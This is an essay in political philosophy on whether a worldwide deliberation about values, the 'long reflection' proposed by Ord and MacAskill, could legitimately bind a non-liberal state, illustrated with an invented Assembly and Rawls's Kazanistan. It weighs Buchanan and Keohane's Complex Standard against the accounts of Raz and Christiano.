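# Could a Worldwide Deliberation About Values Legitimately Bind Non-Liberal States?

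## A worldwide deliberation about values and the states that might refuse it

The long reflection is a proposed period, after the gravest dangers to humanity have passed, in which people would work out what they ultimately value before doing anything irreversible. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized the idea, Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both write as if humanity as a whole would do the reflecting. But the governments of some states, and often their citizens, believe the deepest questions about value have already been answered, and these states might not want to take part in a worldwide inquiry into them.

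Whether the inquiry could still bind that state depends on the inquiry's legitimacy, meaning its right to rule, as distinct from a reputation for having that right. In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for that right, the Complex Standard, which does not require every state to consent. They never discuss the long reflection, so applying their test to it requires some adaptation, starting with a clear account of what the reflection would be.

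### What Ord and MacAskill propose

*What is existential security* quotes a three-phase strategy from Ord's book, in which humanity reaches existential security, holds the long reflection, and then achieves its potential. Ord uses "existential security" to mean that the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin such as an unshakeable tyranny, is low and stays low.

The reflection aims at a final answer to what kind of future would be best. In the passage that Formulalessness' *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces, Ord allows that this answer may be the truth, if moral questions have true answers. If they do not, he would accept whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection or, if disputes remained even then, the best available conciliation between the remaining views. An endnote considers deals in which worldviews divide the galaxies among themselves.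 The proposal therefore does not assume that everyone will agree, which matters a good deal when some of the parties are states with fixed convictions.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, which give very different time spans. Ord guesses that it would take centuries or more, while ordinary life and progress continued, and compares it to the Renaissance. In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he mentioned a million years. His argument starts from past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because he believed it was necessary for some people to live well. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold comparably bad beliefs without noticing, and that they should find this out before committing a civilisation to those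 beliefs for billions of years.

None of these figures is an exact plan. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he did not intend an exact proposal. In the book, he says that people can act before finishing the process, but that they need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before each step that might be irreversible.

### Value lock-in, and why advanced AI comes first

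The proposal is meant to avert value lock-in, which EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines as a state in which people can no longer change the values that determine the long-term future. MacAskill's historical model is the Hundred Schools of Thought, the centuries before China's unification when Confucians, Legalists and other schools competed for influence. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes him describing the present as the global equivalent, in which moral worldviews compete, none has won, and technology could end the contest. Cultures gain on one another through immigration, population growth and better survival in new environments, and if one absorbed the rest, he argues in a passage excerpted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, its values would face much less pressure to change. He wants humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before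 any lock-in.

Historians also call China's era of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, as Crooked Timber remarks. Competition between worldviews kept the question of values open, but the states that harboured those worldviews fought one another relentlessly. Keeping that openness without the wars requires some arrangement among the competitors.

Advanced AI could cause lock-in. Software can be copied exactly and does not age, so a regime that handed the enforcement of its values to AI systems might keep those values in force long after its founders had died. AI is also one of the dangers that has to pass before anyone can reflect safely. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humans control their own future because of their mental abilities, and that machines that outdid them at almost every task might take that control from them.

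MacAskill separates the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want from the problem of deciding what people ought to want. He would solve the first and postpone the second for as long as necessary. In 2018 he called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, although he has some sympathy for the view that moral questions have objective answers. He would rather have the systems construct arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, and leave the judging to people. A reflection that began before advanced AI would not have that help.

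Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that events can happen in this order. He points out that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons, and creating either is the sort of momentous decision that the reflection was supposed to examine beforehand. This is a good objection, and Ord partly concedes it. In his notes he accepts that people may have to lock in a few constraints to minimise lock-in overall, and he suggests making them very hard to overturn but not permanent, as constitutions do.

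MacAskill's recent work has also loosened the sequence. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for the research group Forethought, is named after his term for an intermediate stage in which a society has not reached the best achievable future, and may not yet know what it would be, but is well placed to get close to it. The essay treats the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which fixes the end state in advance, and with solving the most urgent problem and then the next, which he thinks cannot set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once. His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, open options, collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures. A dissenting state would have reason to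 examine the last condition closely, because arrangements that are hard to overturn may also be hard to leave.

The timetable has also changed. MacAskill now holds that the transition to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, is already beginning, so he wants a conception of viatopia to guide decisions during it. In the same month, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argued in *Beyond existential risk* that people can shape the long-term future in ways other than preventing catastrophe, such as by influencing how values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. The reflection may also be short. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that, with AI doing much of the intellectual work, a few years might bring more progress than humans alone could make in a thousand.

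### A conversation, a body, or a process for machines

Such a deliberation could take quite different forms, and the form decides whether anybody needs a right to rule.

Ord mostly describes a conversation. He told Fitch that many people would have other projects, but that anyone could join a public discussion about such matters as whether humanity wants one unified future or a liberal diversity of futures. In another interview he contrasted this discussion with a political battle whose outcome depends on the current balance of power, and said he hoped for conclusions that people in a thousand years would still accept. Nobody has to obey a conversation of this kind, and a government that dislikes it can stay away.

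A convened body, by contrast, has members, procedures and findings. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, treats the reflection partly as a problem of institutional design, and suggests learning from the making of the US Constitution, the United Nations and treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of these impose obligations. Aldred lists only one source under the heading "opposers and defectors".

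People could also hand the process to AI systems. MacAskill's version keeps humans as the judges, though he allows that they might gradually transfer decisions to machines over a very long time. Stocker considers the most extreme option, in which a machine does the whole reflection, and finds it inadequate. All human thinking to date amounts, on one estimate, to about 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer might perform 10^42 every second, so a machine might finish the reflection in days. A government would then face a completed answer without having had time to dispute any step of it, and anyone who proposed to act on that answer would need a very strong justification.

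The deliberation becomes binding once someone has to protect it. In a comment under MichaelA's collection, a reader asked how anyone could stop a state or company from taking an irreversible step on its own during the deliberation, and said that only a totalitarian world government seemed able to. MichaelA replied that the reflection requires preventing only acts that might turn out to be major and irreversible mistakes, but admitted that nobody has a detailed account of how to do this. Stocker is more pessimistic. He argues that the first group to explore the galaxy might gain more than it would lose by cutting the reflection short, and concludes that because everyone would know this, only authoritarian institutions could make people wait. Even on MichaelA's view, someone has to enforce a pause, which means imposing rules before the deliberation ends.

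### The Assembly and its three rules

The running example from here on is an invented body, the Assembly. States set it up by treaty to carry out the long reflection, and it deliberates for decades. It is a global governance institution, that is, an international body that issues rules and attaches consequences to compliance without having the full functions of a government. It can issue three rules:

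1. The pause. While the deliberation lasts, no state takes irreversible steps, such as making permanent claims on resources beyond Earth.
2. Access. States let their residents read the findings and take part.
3. The settlement. The final findings govern how states use common resources.

These make very different demands. The pause restrains what a state does outside its borders and requires no belief from anyone, and it stays close to Ord's condition that people be confident before each irreversible step. Access concerns what people inside the country may read and say. Dropping it would avoid some disputes, but the Assembly would then hear from Kazakhs or Peruvians only what their governments chose to pass on, and it could hardly claim to have consulted humanity. The settlement demands the most, because states might never be able to reverse a use of distant galaxies once it was under way.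 But a dissenting state would lose much less if the Assembly's findings supported Ord's conciliation, with a share for each worldview, than if they supported a single plan for everything.

### Kazanistan and its grounds for refusing

The state that refuses is Kazanistan, an imaginary country from *The Law of Peoples* (1999) by the American philosopher John Rawls. Kazanistan favours Islam, and only Muslims may hold its highest offices. People of other faiths can practise their religion without fear, the government consults the different groups in society before it decides, and the country does not seek conquest. Rawls called a non-liberal society that is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its members a "decent people", and he thought liberal peoples should tolerate it. Non-liberal states are all those that do not grant their members equal political rights and freedoms, so they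 also include much worse governments. Kazanistan is the harder case because nobody can dismiss its objections as a cover for cruelty.

Kazanistan might also object to how the Assembly came to exist. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. If that happened, Kazanistan would be outside the coalition that built the technology that made a long reflection possible.

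Kazanistan's refusal could mean several things that call for different answers. It might refuse the results. Suppose it sends delegates, argues for decades and loses, and the Assembly finds that states should use common resources to create as many happy minds as possible, including digital ones. Kazanistan's scholars think this monstrous. They can reject this finding and still accept that the Assembly was a fair place to argue, much as a government can resent a trade ruling and stay in the trade organisation.

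Kazanistan might instead refuse the procedure. The Assembly gives all participants equal standing whatever their religion, and lets any of them criticise any doctrine. In Rawls's account, Kazanistan does hear dissent, but it hears people as members of groups and reserves its highest offices for one faith. Its government could object that the Assembly's rules of debate had decided an important question against it before the debate began. This objection would be strongest against the access rule, which would bring the Assembly's way of arguing into Kazanistan's own towns.

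The deepest refusal rejects the premise that ultimate values are open to revision. A believer who takes the ends of human life from revelation may think it a mistake to treat them as something to inquire into. Formulalessness raises a similar concern, that making reflectiveness the main test of a value is already a large assumption, and that after a long deliberation the participants may come to think that anyone who disagrees has simply not reflected enough. MacAskill's hopes are open to the same charge. He writes, in lines quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if lock-in is going to happen either way, the values that win should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", though he thinks it better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. The blog accuses him of neglecting conscience and of being politically obtuse as a result, which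 seems fair as far as it goes. A preference for exploratory values is a position on what matters, and a devout citizen of Kazanistan need not share it.

But rejecting the premise does not by itself give a state a reason to break the pause. Kazanistan can be certain that it knows the purpose of human life and also agree that no state, including itself, should claim the stars while others are still deliberating.

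If a worldwide deliberation like the Assembly's met the Complex Standard, could it legitimately bind a non-liberal state that rejects its results, procedure or premise? Buchanan and Keohane wrote the standard in 2006 for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes and applies the rules of trade between states.

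## What it means for an institution to have the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. By ruling they mean issuing rules and trying to get others to follow them by penalizing those who break them, rewarding those who keep them, or both. They use the dispute over the WTO to draw the distinction. Its critics know that most governments accept its rulings, so when they call it illegitimate, they mean that it has no right to make them.

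An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. If the Assembly's broadcasts persuaded nearly everyone on Earth, including Kazanistan's citizens, that it was the proper judge of humanity's future, it would have sociological legitimacy but might still have no right to rule. Nor does Kazanistan's refusal show that the Assembly lacks that right. Belief still matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane expect international bodies to thrive only if democratic publics regard them as legitimate. The Assembly would need support beyond those publics, since a state without a democratic public could also wreck its work.

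### Reasons that do not depend on the rule

Buchanan and Keohane define an institution as having the right to rule if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to those rules have moral, content-independent reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere when others do.

The second part is needed because someone can be justified in giving instructions without having authority. In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, Scherz recounts the philosopher David Enoch's example of a passenger who takes charge in an emergency and shouts for everyone to move to the left. She does nothing wrong, and the others have good reason to move, because moving together will save lives. Enoch denies that she has authority over them at that point, although she might acquire it if people kept relying on her.

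A content-independent reason to follow a rule is one that does not depend on judging that particular rule to be good. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow each of them, including those she considers useless. Suppose the Assembly decides that an automated mine on an asteroid counts as an irreversible step, and Kazanistan's engineers disagree. If only the merits mattered, the government could simply go by its engineers' judgment. But if it has a content-independent reason to respect the Assembly's decisions, it has some reason to comply even if the engineers are right.

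Buchanan and Keohane call the rules of a legitimate institution "presumptively binding", which means other reasons can outweigh them. Unlike the member in the club example, Kazanistan did not agree to join, so its reason to comply would have to come from somewhere else.

Buchanan and Keohane base an institution's right to rule on the goods it provides. An institution that passes their Complex Standard, which combines democratic consent, substantive tests and openness to outside criticism, supplies goods that people could not readily get without it. It can supply them reliably only if the parties coordinate, which is hard if each party judges every rule afresh. So the parties have to treat the fact that the institution issued a rule as a reason to follow it. The value of the goods also gives everyone else a reason not to interfere.

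This argument does not rely on a promise, so it could apply to Kazanistan. It would be stronger for goods that depend more on Kazanistan's cooperation, although Buchanan and Keohane do not discuss such differences. A single state that breaks the pause may ruin it for everyone, while little is lost if a single government does not study the Assembly's findings.

Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the right to rule is a moral notion, and that an institution can have it without serving the interests of everyone under its rules. A government may do better by treating an institution's rules as binding than by calculating the effect of each one, which makes doing so prudent. But it still makes sense to ask whether an institution that serves one's interests is legitimate, so legitimacy is not simply a matter of self-interest.

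### Less than the authority of a state

Most philosophers who write about legitimacy have the state in mind, and they usually mean something stronger. Buchanan and Keohane list three parts of this stronger notion: a moral obligation to obey all the institution's rules, a justification for using coercion to enforce them, and a justification for using coercion to keep rivals out of its domain. If the Assembly had this kind of legitimacy, Kazanistan would be morally obliged to obey even its pettiest directives, and the Assembly would be justified in forcing it to. The Assembly would also be justified in shutting down a rival congress that Kazanistan had convened for peoples who base their view of life's purpose on revelation. It would be strange for the Assembly to have that power, since its purpose is to keep questions of value open.

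Buchanan and Keohane think this notion is too strong for global bodies, because such bodies generally have no coercive power and do not claim that much authority. They even doubt that it is the only appropriate notion for states, since some states have divided their sovereignty among several levels of government and the European Union exists alongside its members.

Their case for judging global bodies by the weaker notion of legitimacy depends on how much authority those bodies claim. It fits the WTO well enough, but it would not apply to an Assembly whose officials intercepted spacecraft, because that Assembly would claim much more authority than the WTO does. This matters because the reflection needs someone to protect it from states that will not wait. Its defenders cannot establish legitimacy in the weak sense and then use it to justify powers that require legitimacy in the strong sense.

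Scherz's *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power* defines legitimacy much as Buchanan and Keohane do, but distinguishes between those subject to a legitimate institution, who have weighty content-independent reasons to comply, and those outside it, who have reasons not to interfere. She treats legitimacy as a normative power, an ability to change other people's rights and duties, which is more than permission to issue instructions.

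On her division, what Kazanistan owes the Assembly depends largely on whether, having refused its treaty, Kazanistan counts as subject to it or as an outsider. Buchanan and Keohane's wording, in which people have reasons to comply "and/or" not to interfere, leaves this open. If Kazanistan is an outsider, it owes the Assembly only non-interference.

### Why legitimacy asks for less than justice

Buchanan and Keohane set the bar for legitimacy below the bar for justice because judgments of legitimacy help people with different moral views agree on which institution to support. Nobody asks whether the rule of the road is legitimate, because drivers need to agree on a side and hardly care which. With trade, all governments may want some institution to regulate it, and may think any of several candidates better than none, but their interests and moral views lead them to prefer different ones.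 They have to agree on which institution to support before it can coordinate anything for them. If they can agree that one of the candidates is legitimate, they can all support it for moral reasons despite their different moral views.

This kind of support has advantages over support based on self-interest. People care how fairly an anti-pollution regime shares out its costs, as well as whether it cleans the air. Interests change and threats stop being credible, but a moral commitment may survive both. This would be valuable in a deliberation that lasts for decades or longer, because a state that needed the Assembly's protection when it joined might later be strong enough to ignore it.

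Parties who disagree about justice would never settle on the same institution if each insisted that it be fully just by its own standards. Buchanan and Keohane add that this demand would be self-defeating even if everyone agreed about justice, because progress towards justice requires effective institutions, and people who withheld support from every imperfect one would not get them. Calling an institution legitimate but flawed also directs its critics towards reforming it rather than rejecting it outright.

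The Assembly's task provides a further reason for the lower standard, one that Buchanan and Keohane had no occasion to consider. The Assembly is meant to find out what people should ultimately value, including what justice requires. Nobody could certify it as fully just until it had finished, so requiring full justice at the outset would prevent it from ever starting.

But even the lower bar requires some common ground. Buchanan and Keohane say that questions of legitimacy arise only where there is considerable disagreement about how to design institutions, and that people can reach agreement only if they share a view of which moral considerations are relevant. Kazanistan probably shares enough with liberal states to judge a trade body, since its government can see whether the officials cheat or whether people go hungry because of their rules. It is harder to find shared standards for a body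 that inquires into the purpose of human life. Kazanistan's scholars may say that the relevant consideration is fidelity to revelation, which the Assembly's founders would never accept as a test. The disagreement need not extend to the pause, however, which does not require anyone to share a belief.

### A state that denies having the reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have.

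Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that the theory clearly contains:

1. People conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they try to follow the authority's directives than if they do not.
2. The matter is one where conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.

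When Raz's conditions for authority hold, a directive gives its subjects a reason to comply and also excludes acting on certain reasons against complying. It therefore binds them more strongly than the presumption Buchanan and Keohane describe.

This account suits a state that shares the authority's aims and is worse at achieving them alone. Kazanistan, however, may deny that it has the reasons in question. Raz holds that reasons are facts, and that a person can have a reason without believing it. On this view, if Kazanistan has reason to leave distant resources open to others, its denial changes nothing. In a 1998 paper that Kirby discusses, Raz says of objectors such as Nazis and religious extremists, "They are the people we need a government to control." Kazanistan is nothing like them, but by the same logic a sincere religious error would not release it from the authority either.

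Yet in 2006, Raz also wrote that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that two of Raz's positions conflict. Raz claims that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant because their own judgment led them to recognise it, which is true only if they believe it is legitimate. He also wants governments to be able to act on true views of the good that some citizens reject, which requires that an authority's legitimacy not depend on whether citizens believe in it.

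Kirby examines several weaker versions of the test. One requires only that people be able to reach the belief through proper inquiry. But inquiry into abortion or animal rights has entrenched the disagreement, so an authority that relied on a contested view would often still fail. Another requires only that people be able to reach the belief "in principle". Kirby imagines that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory is true, and that Rawls, starting from his own beliefs, studies it at length and cannot accept it. Kirby thinks Rawls could have accepted it in principle only in the sense that he might have done so had he been someone else, which is morally irrelevant.

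Much the same could happen to Kazanistan after decades of argument in the Assembly. If the Assembly's authority does not depend on belief, Kazanistan is bound by reasons that its scholars may never be able to see. If it does, the Assembly has no authority over Kazanistan on questions where honest inquiry would leave those scholars unpersuaded, and these are most likely to be the ultimate questions.

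The service conception also faces a difficulty specific to a long reflection. People would convene the Assembly because they did not yet know what ultimate reasons they had. Until it finishes, nobody can show that Kazanistan would act better on those reasons by following its settlement. Afterwards, they could show this only by relying on the findings that Kazanistan disputes. The case for the pause avoids this circularity because keeping options open is useful on almost any view of what matters, though not to a government that believes it has a duty to act at once.

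Kazanistan could also appeal to the second condition and say that faith is a matter on which deciding for oneself takes priority. According to Scherz, Raz concedes that the condition frames this problem without solving it. Scherz proposes that reasons concerning only oneself cannot ground authority unless one has authorised it. She imagines being stranded alone on an island where loudspeakers issue commands. She would do no wrong by ignoring them, however well informed they were.

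States are rarely in that position, since most of what they do affects other peoples or their own citizens. How Kazanistan's believers worship is close to the island case, but a permanent claim on another star system plainly is not. Neither is a government decision about what Kazanistan's residents may read, because the government would be choosing for other people.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects to the basis of the service conception, arguing that the fact that someone would do better by obeying is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Scherz illustrates this with a case from Leslie Green, in which Carol is an excellent investment adviser and David would certainly do best by following her advice. This would justify David in putting her in charge of his money, but she is not in charge of it until he does so. This seems right, and it counts against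 resting the Assembly's authority on the quality of its thinking. However good its philosophers and AI systems were, their excellence would give Kazanistan only a reason to listen and perhaps to join.

*Against Deference to Authority* raises a separate objection to Raz's exclusionary reasons. It argues that an automatic but defeasible habit of obeying the state would probably lead to better outcomes than exclusionary deference, so Raz, who justifies authority by its results, should give up the exclusion. The defeasible habit that remains is much like Buchanan and Keohane's presumption. Their account is also easier to defend to Kazanistan, because it does not require anyone to know its people's ultimate reasons. Its government would only have to accept that some goods, such as protection from a ruinous race for resources, are worth supporting an imperfect institution for. It could deny this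 too, though that would be stranger.

### From hearing to being forced

These accounts attach different demands to a right to rule, and "bind" can mean any of them. Applied to Kazanistan, the demands run from light to heavy:

1. Hear the findings. The government receives them and considers them.
2. Answer them publicly. It says which findings it rejects and why.
3. Do not obstruct. It leaves other states free to deliberate and to follow the Assembly's rules.
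4. Comply. It follows a rule itself, even one it thinks mistaken.
5. Be made to comply. Others impose costs on it until it does, from lost trade benefits up to armed force.

Each step is harder to justify than the last, so anyone who claims that the Assembly may bind Kazanistan has to say which step they mean. An argument that Kazanistan must not obstruct the Assembly does not show that Kazanistan must comply with it.

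The first two steps require very little authority. Scherz gives some support for the second. Following the philosopher Thomas Christiano, she argues that a state that stays out of an institution with a morally mandatory aim, such as securing peace, must show how it will serve that aim another way. Preventing a scramble for the stars is plausibly such an aim, while discovering the final truth about value is less obviously one. So Kazanistan would more clearly owe a public answer about the pause than about philosophy. Its government could answer by stating that it holds a doctrine by revelation. This would not concede, as the government might fear, that revelation is open to debate.

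The third step is the least that Buchanan and Keohane's notion of legitimacy demands of anyone. The fifth is only partly covered by this weaker notion, which allows officials with the right to rule to attach costs to breaking rules but does not give them a general licence to use force. Buchanan and Keohane do not say whether officials could be justified in penalising a state for not complying when that state had reason only not to interfere. This matters a great deal for a state that refuses to join.

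The Assembly's three rules fall at different points on this scale. A state that breaks the pause also obstructs it, because one breach can spoil it for everybody, so a defender of the pause can get the result of the fourth step by establishing only the third. The temptation to go on to the fifth step is also strongest for the pause, because penalties imposed after a state makes a permanent claim might come too late to undo it.

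A government that restricts criticism of the official faith would have to change its own laws to let people read and take part. Access therefore belongs at the fourth step, even though it sounds like a demand only not to obstruct. A weaker rule, under which the government received the findings and passed them to its scholars, would belong at the first.

Which step the settlement falls on depends on what the Assembly finds. Under Ord's conciliation it falls on the third, because Kazanistan mainly has to leave the other worldviews' shares alone. Under a single plan it falls on the fourth, because Kazanistan has to help carry out an answer to the question on which it rejects the Assembly's judgment.

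## State consent as the test of legitimacy

Kazanistan can reply to all of these demands that it never signed the treaty that created the Assembly. In international law this is usually a good answer, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Many people have also thought that consent gives an international body its right to rule.

The International Legal Pedigree View, as Buchanan and Keohane call it, holds that a global governance institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by consent, following the recognised procedures of international law. A weaker version holds that this origin establishes only a strong presumption of legitimacy. A more demanding version requires states to reaffirm their consent periodically, because they have an interest in checking that the institution does what they created it to do.

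The view would suit a deliberation about values because anyone can check who signed a treaty without taking a position on what matters in life, and Kazanistan's signature counts for as much as Norway's. But the view concerns only how an institution came into being. Thirty other states could create the Assembly by a valid treaty, and it would pass this test without having any authority over Kazanistan. To protect itself, Kazanistan needs a stronger rule. It could claim that the Assembly has no right to rule anybody unless every state consents, or only that the Assembly has no right to rule the states that refuse.

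### The case against requiring every state's consent

Buchanan and Keohane argue first that state consent is not sufficient for legitimacy. Many governments are illegitimate because they are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights. Their consent cannot give an institution the right to rule because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". If a junta that tortures its opponents signs the Assembly's treaty, its signature gives the Assembly no authority over those opponents.

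Buchanan and Keohane then ask why state consent should be even a necessary condition of legitimacy. A defender might concede that tyrannies deserve no respect but argue that strong states will find it harder to exploit weak ones if everyone pretends that all states are moral agents worthy of respect. Buchanan and Keohane reply that people who take human rights seriously cannot consistently keep up this pretence. The defender might then drop the pretence and propose, for the sake of people everywhere, that no institution counts as legitimate without the consent of all states. They answer that this would protect weak states but also mean "giving a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Under this rule, if a single dictator declined to join, the Assembly would be illegitimate even if it could prevent a ruinous race for resources in space.

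Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that weak states need the protection of state consent. Weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions, and Buchanan and Keohane think powerful states generally threaten them less when acting inside those institutions than outside them. This empirical claim is the least secure part of their case. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, a conference paper on the Complex Standard, calls it highly contentious and points out that some global institutions do not represent weak states on equal terms, or at all.

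The veto argument is strong, but it defeats only the first of the claims Kazanistan could make. It shows that one state's refusal should not deprive an institution of its right to rule the others. A state that asks only to be left out is not vetoing anything, unless the institution cannot work without it. The pause may require Kazanistan's participation, but the access rule does not, because Norwegians can read the Assembly's findings whether or not Kazanistan's residents do.

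### The consent that Buchanan and Keohane keep

Under the Complex Standard, Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They call this the democratic channel of accountability. Summaries of the standard often give the impression that it dispenses with consent.

They arrive at this formula by qualifying a simpler one. Imposing rules on a democratic people without its agreement seems an obvious violation of its right to govern itself. But that right has limits, since a majority that uses fair elections to persecute a minority is not immune to sanctions, so only the consent of democracies that respect rights counts. These democracies do not all have to agree. A few may prefer isolation (Switzerland joined the United Nations only in 2002), and if a democracy waging an unjust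 war opposed a body meant to restrain such wars, its opposition would hardly discredit that body. They do not work out how states should keep giving their consent, but suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty.

They give three reasons why even this consent is not sufficient:

1. It is often hardly voluntary. A small democracy that stayed out of the WTO would suffer serious costs, and consent is generally thought to confer legitimacy only when it is substantially voluntary.
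2. The chain of delegation is long. Even within a democracy, officials decide many things that voters never do, and a global body adds further links, until the influence of the popular will is "merely nominal".
3. Democracies answer to their own citizens. Many people whom global institutions affect live elsewhere, and because democracies tend to be richer, making an institution accountable to them may harm the interests of the world's poorest people.

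Karlsson Schaffer asks why anyone should treat the consent of democracies as necessary if it is so defective. A reasonable answer, which Buchanan and Keohane do not give, is that refusal can be stronger evidence than acceptance. Democracies that would lose a lot by staying out of the Assembly might join for that reason alone, so their acceptance would be only weak evidence in its favour. If most rights-respecting democracies refused anyway, that would be strong evidence against it.

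His other complaint is harder to answer. The standard gives no method for weighing democracies against one another, so it does not settle whether India counts for more than Iceland, or what happens when democracies disagree. The Assembly would face this problem immediately. If a coalition of democracies built superintelligence together, as MacAskill hopes, and then convened the Assembly, the Assembly would meet the democratic condition from its first day. The condition would therefore be easiest to meet when people outside the coalition most needed protection from it.

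### Why not a world democracy?

If the problem is that democracies neglect outsiders, the natural remedy is to give everyone an equal say in how global institutions operate. Buchanan and Keohane call this the Global Democracy View and reject it for now, mainly because the conditions for it do not exist.

No worldwide political structure could exercise democratic control. A federation of existing states would inherit the defects of its members, many of which lack legitimacy. There is also no global public whose members habitually discuss common problems and broadly agree on which matters they should decide together. People do not share a framework for deliberating about a common interest, or even agree that some form of world government is needed. A democracy worth having also includes a free press, an active civil society, protection for minorities and checks on officials, as well as elections.

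A long reflection would require several of the same things. The Assembly is meant to have the world's people deliberate together about their common future, so it would have to help create the global public whose absence rules out global democracy. If it succeeded over some decades, Buchanan and Keohane's main objection would weaken, and people might fairly demand that the Assembly answer to them by vote. Their argument concerns conditions in 2006 and what they thought foreseeable then, and they offer the whole standard only "for the time being".

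A worldwide vote would not necessarily help Kazanistan, though, because a small, devout people would lose a vote on the purpose of human life just as it would in an assembly of liberal states.

### Neither a veto nor a channel

Under the standard, Kazanistan therefore has no veto, and neither does any other single state. Because Kazanistan is not a democracy, neither its agreement nor its refusal affects the Assembly's legitimacy.

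The arguments for this conclusion do not quite fit Kazanistan, however. Buchanan and Keohane deny that consent can transfer legitimacy when a state is undemocratic *and* systematically violates human rights. Kazanistan is undemocratic, but it respects basic rights and consults its people before deciding. It is also not one of the tyrannies that the veto argument is about. When Buchanan and Keohane reject a global federation, they describe the defective states more broadly, as undemocratic *or* lacking some other quality necessary for legitimacy. Kazanistan fails on this wording, but they give no argument for the broader description and do not discuss decent non-liberal states.

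So the case for ignoring Kazanistan's consent assumes that only democracies can speak for their people. A defender of the standard could reply that Kazanistan's government, however considerate, cannot show that its people would give the same answer. This has some force, particularly for the women or religious minorities whom the consultation may hear only through their group's leaders. But it is a reason to give Kazanistan's consent less weight, not to ignore it as the standard does. Respect for a people may also be a separate reason to heed its refusal, even if consent is not what makes institutions legitimate.

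### Consent as fair agreement

Christiano is a better opponent for Buchanan and Keohane than the consent theorist they answer. They cite Yoram Dinstein, a law professor who had put the consent view forcefully in comments on their draft, and Karlsson Schaffer thinks they attack a straw man. Christiano shares most of their moral starting points. He is a democrat, and a cosmopolitan in the sense that he thinks political arrangements should serve the interests of all persons.

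*Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (Christiano 2015) begins from state consent because states are still by far the best means of making large-scale power answerable to people. International bodies have almost no direct accountability to ordinary people, so any say people have in international rules will come through their governments. Consent also creates duties clearly and publicly. A state that signs a treaty owes the other signatories compliance because it agreed, whatever it thinks of a particular clause, so it has a familiar kind of content-independent reason to comply.

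In his *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), Christiano objects to Buchanan and Keohane that an institution's good results do not by themselves give anyone a reason to follow its rules that are not good, since people could simply comply when it tells them to do good things. Buchanan and Keohane's appeal to coordination answers this objection for the pause, but much less well for a finding about ultimate value.

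Christiano does not accept consent in its traditional form either. The consenting states must represent their people, and international experts may make rules only within aims that the states have set. Negotiations must be fair as well as free from force and fraud, which rules out the pressure that rich or heavily armed states can apply. Ideally, states would bargain with power in proportion to their populations and what they have at stake. Christiano admits that nobody can fully achieve this while wealth is so unequal. He suggests two partial remedies, open multilateral conferences and coalitions of poor countries modelled on trade unions.

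Christiano's last modification limits the right to refuse. Some aims are morally mandatory and require wide cooperation: peace and security, protection from the worst human rights violations, avoiding environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty, and a decent system of trade. Nearly all states have endorsed these aims but reasonably disagree about how to achieve them, and consent gives them room to experiment. A state may therefore turn down a particular arrangement in good faith if it explains why and proposes a feasible alternative. It then has what he calls a qualified immunity, meaning that others cannot impose the obligation on it.

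A state loses the immunity if its refusal is irrational, unscrupulous or self-defeating. Rejecting what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists believe about the climate is irrational, and free-riding on others' efforts is unscrupulous. Christiano's example of self-defeat is a group that insists on its own rules of the road because they would be better if everyone adopted them. Other states may then pressure, or perhaps even coerce, the refusing state if doing so is proportionate and prudent.

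This is the best form of the consent view for Kazanistan, and it leaves Kazanistan considerably better placed than the Pedigree View's critics do. As Scherz's use of Christiano implied, Kazanistan could not reject the pause without offering another way to serve the pause's aim. Offering a rival pause with different terms might be self-defeating, for the same reason that rival rules of the road are. But Christiano expects competing associations to form where they do not undermine the aim, so Kazanistan could hold its own congress of believers alongside the Assembly, and the two might learn from each other. The settlement is not on Christiano's list. No one has persuaded nearly all states that they must agree on what the future is for, so a government that declined to treat the Assembly's answer as binding would need no excuse.

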